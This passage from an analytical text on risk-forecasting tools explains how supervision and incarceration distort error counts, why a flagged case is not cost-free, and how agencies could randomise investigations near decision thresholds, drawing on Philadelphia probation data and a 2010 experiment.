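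Close supervision can also make a forecast look better than it was, because officers who meet someone every week are more likely to notice a crime than those who meet him once a month. But in Philadelphia, nearly half of the high-risk caseload was in jail on any given day, so some people may have counted as false positives only because they had no chance to offend. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police list both imprisonment and the unknown effects of earlier police action among the risks to their domestic abuse tool. If a force retrains its software on such records, the software can learn to rate the people who benefited most from intervention as low risk.

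A related weakness of the usual cost matrix is that it assigns zero cost to a correctly flagged case, as if flagging someone always prevented the harm. In the 2001 cases, Version C of the Philadelphia software correctly flagged 472 serious offenders and produced 1,781 false positives, or about four for each offender found. If closer supervision would have stopped only one in five of those offenders, the department would have supervised about 19 people flagged in error for each offender it stopped. A leader who accepts ten false positives to avoid a miss might reject that ratio, but she could not learn it from the error counts alone.

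An experiment can measure such effects. *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders* (Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues, 2010) describes one in which researchers used an earlier forecasting model to identify 1,559 low-risk people in Philadelphia and randomly assigned them to the usual number of office visits or to fewer. Those with fewer visits didn't offend noticeably more. This result supported lighter supervision for people far below the threshold, but it provides little evidence about people near the threshold, the only people a moderate change in r would affect.

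To learn what a different ratio would do, an agency would have to randomise which cases it investigates among those with scores between the two ratios' thresholds. For a child-welfare agency whose admissible ratios run from 5 to 20, these are the families with scores between 0.048 and 0.167. The agency could investigate some of them at random, follow them all and compare how many children came to harm. A lottery would be easier to justify for these families than for any others, because either investigating or not investigating them is consistent with the agency's values. But the agency would still leave some children in danger whom it might have found, and would have to explain to some parents that investigators came because of a random draw.
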